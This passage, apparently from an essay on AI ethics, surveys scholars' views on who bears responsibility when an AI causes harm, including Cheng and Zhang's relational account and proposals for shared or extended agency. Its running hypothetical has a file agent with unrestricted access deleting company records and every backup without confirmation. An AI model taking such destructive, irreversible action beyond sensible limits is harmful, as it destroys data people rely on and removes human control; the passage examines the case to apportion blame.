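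Cheng and Zhang argue that people should not try to close the gap by treating AI as a moral person. They reject the "moral Turing test", a version of Turing's test for moral answers, because a machine can write caring sentences without caring about anyone. They also think blaming the machine hides the people behind it. An accident usually involves several people and technical components, which the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls "many hands" and "many things". A company that announced "the AI deleted the records" would name one cause and leave out the loose instruction, the unrestricted access and the missing backup.

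Cheng and Zhang therefore disagree with Hu and colleagues about design. Hu and colleagues see making AI more human as a way to keep people alert to its wrongs. Cheng and Zhang cite research in which people blamed robots for failed interactions because they thought the robots had human-like minds, and regard this as a danger. Both findings suggest that people blame things they believe have minds, so a friendly name and voice might make customers angrier about the lost records but direct some of that anger away from the company.

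Cheng and Zhang propose that responsibility emerges in dealings between people and machines, rather than being a property that a machine has or lacks. In their model, a person perceives a robot, meets it in a particular situation and then feels an ethical demand to respond. They wrote about machines with bodies, such as companion robots and autonomous vehicles, and the model is difficult to apply to a file agent, which people don't see or physically encounter. Their advice on governance, organised around anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness, applies more easily. For the company, anticipation could mean testing the agent on copies of its files, and inclusion could mean consulting the staff who use the records before giving the agent access to them.

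Some scholars doubt that the problem is set up correctly. Chen, in *Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Moral Agents*, argues that the gap exists only because of how machine ethics conceives of artificial agents, and that legal and political theory had conceptions of artificial agents with moral capacities long before. *On the Ethical Responsibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper from Shanghai University, rejects both treating intelligent machines as slaves and making them moral agents in their own right. It proposes an extended agent that includes people and machines, and assigns responsibility to all the parties connected with the machine. This suits the case of the deleted records, where several people contributed, but it does not specify how much responsibility each of them bears. Ye was more specific, recommending that lawyers work out separate duties of care for the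 designers, makers, sellers, buyers and users of self-driving cars.

On that approach, the developer should probably answer for letting the agent delete files without confirmation, and the company for the unrestricted access and the missing backup. The manager had less control over what went wrong than either of them. But suppose the developer had tested the agent thoroughly, the company had restricted its access and kept backups, and the agent had still destroyed every copy in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Cheng and Zhang insist that responsibility must ultimately rest with humans, but they do not show that any human would deserve blame in this case. A law could still require the company or the developer to compensate customers even though nobody had done anything wrong, as some laws require a dog's owner to pay even if he was careful.
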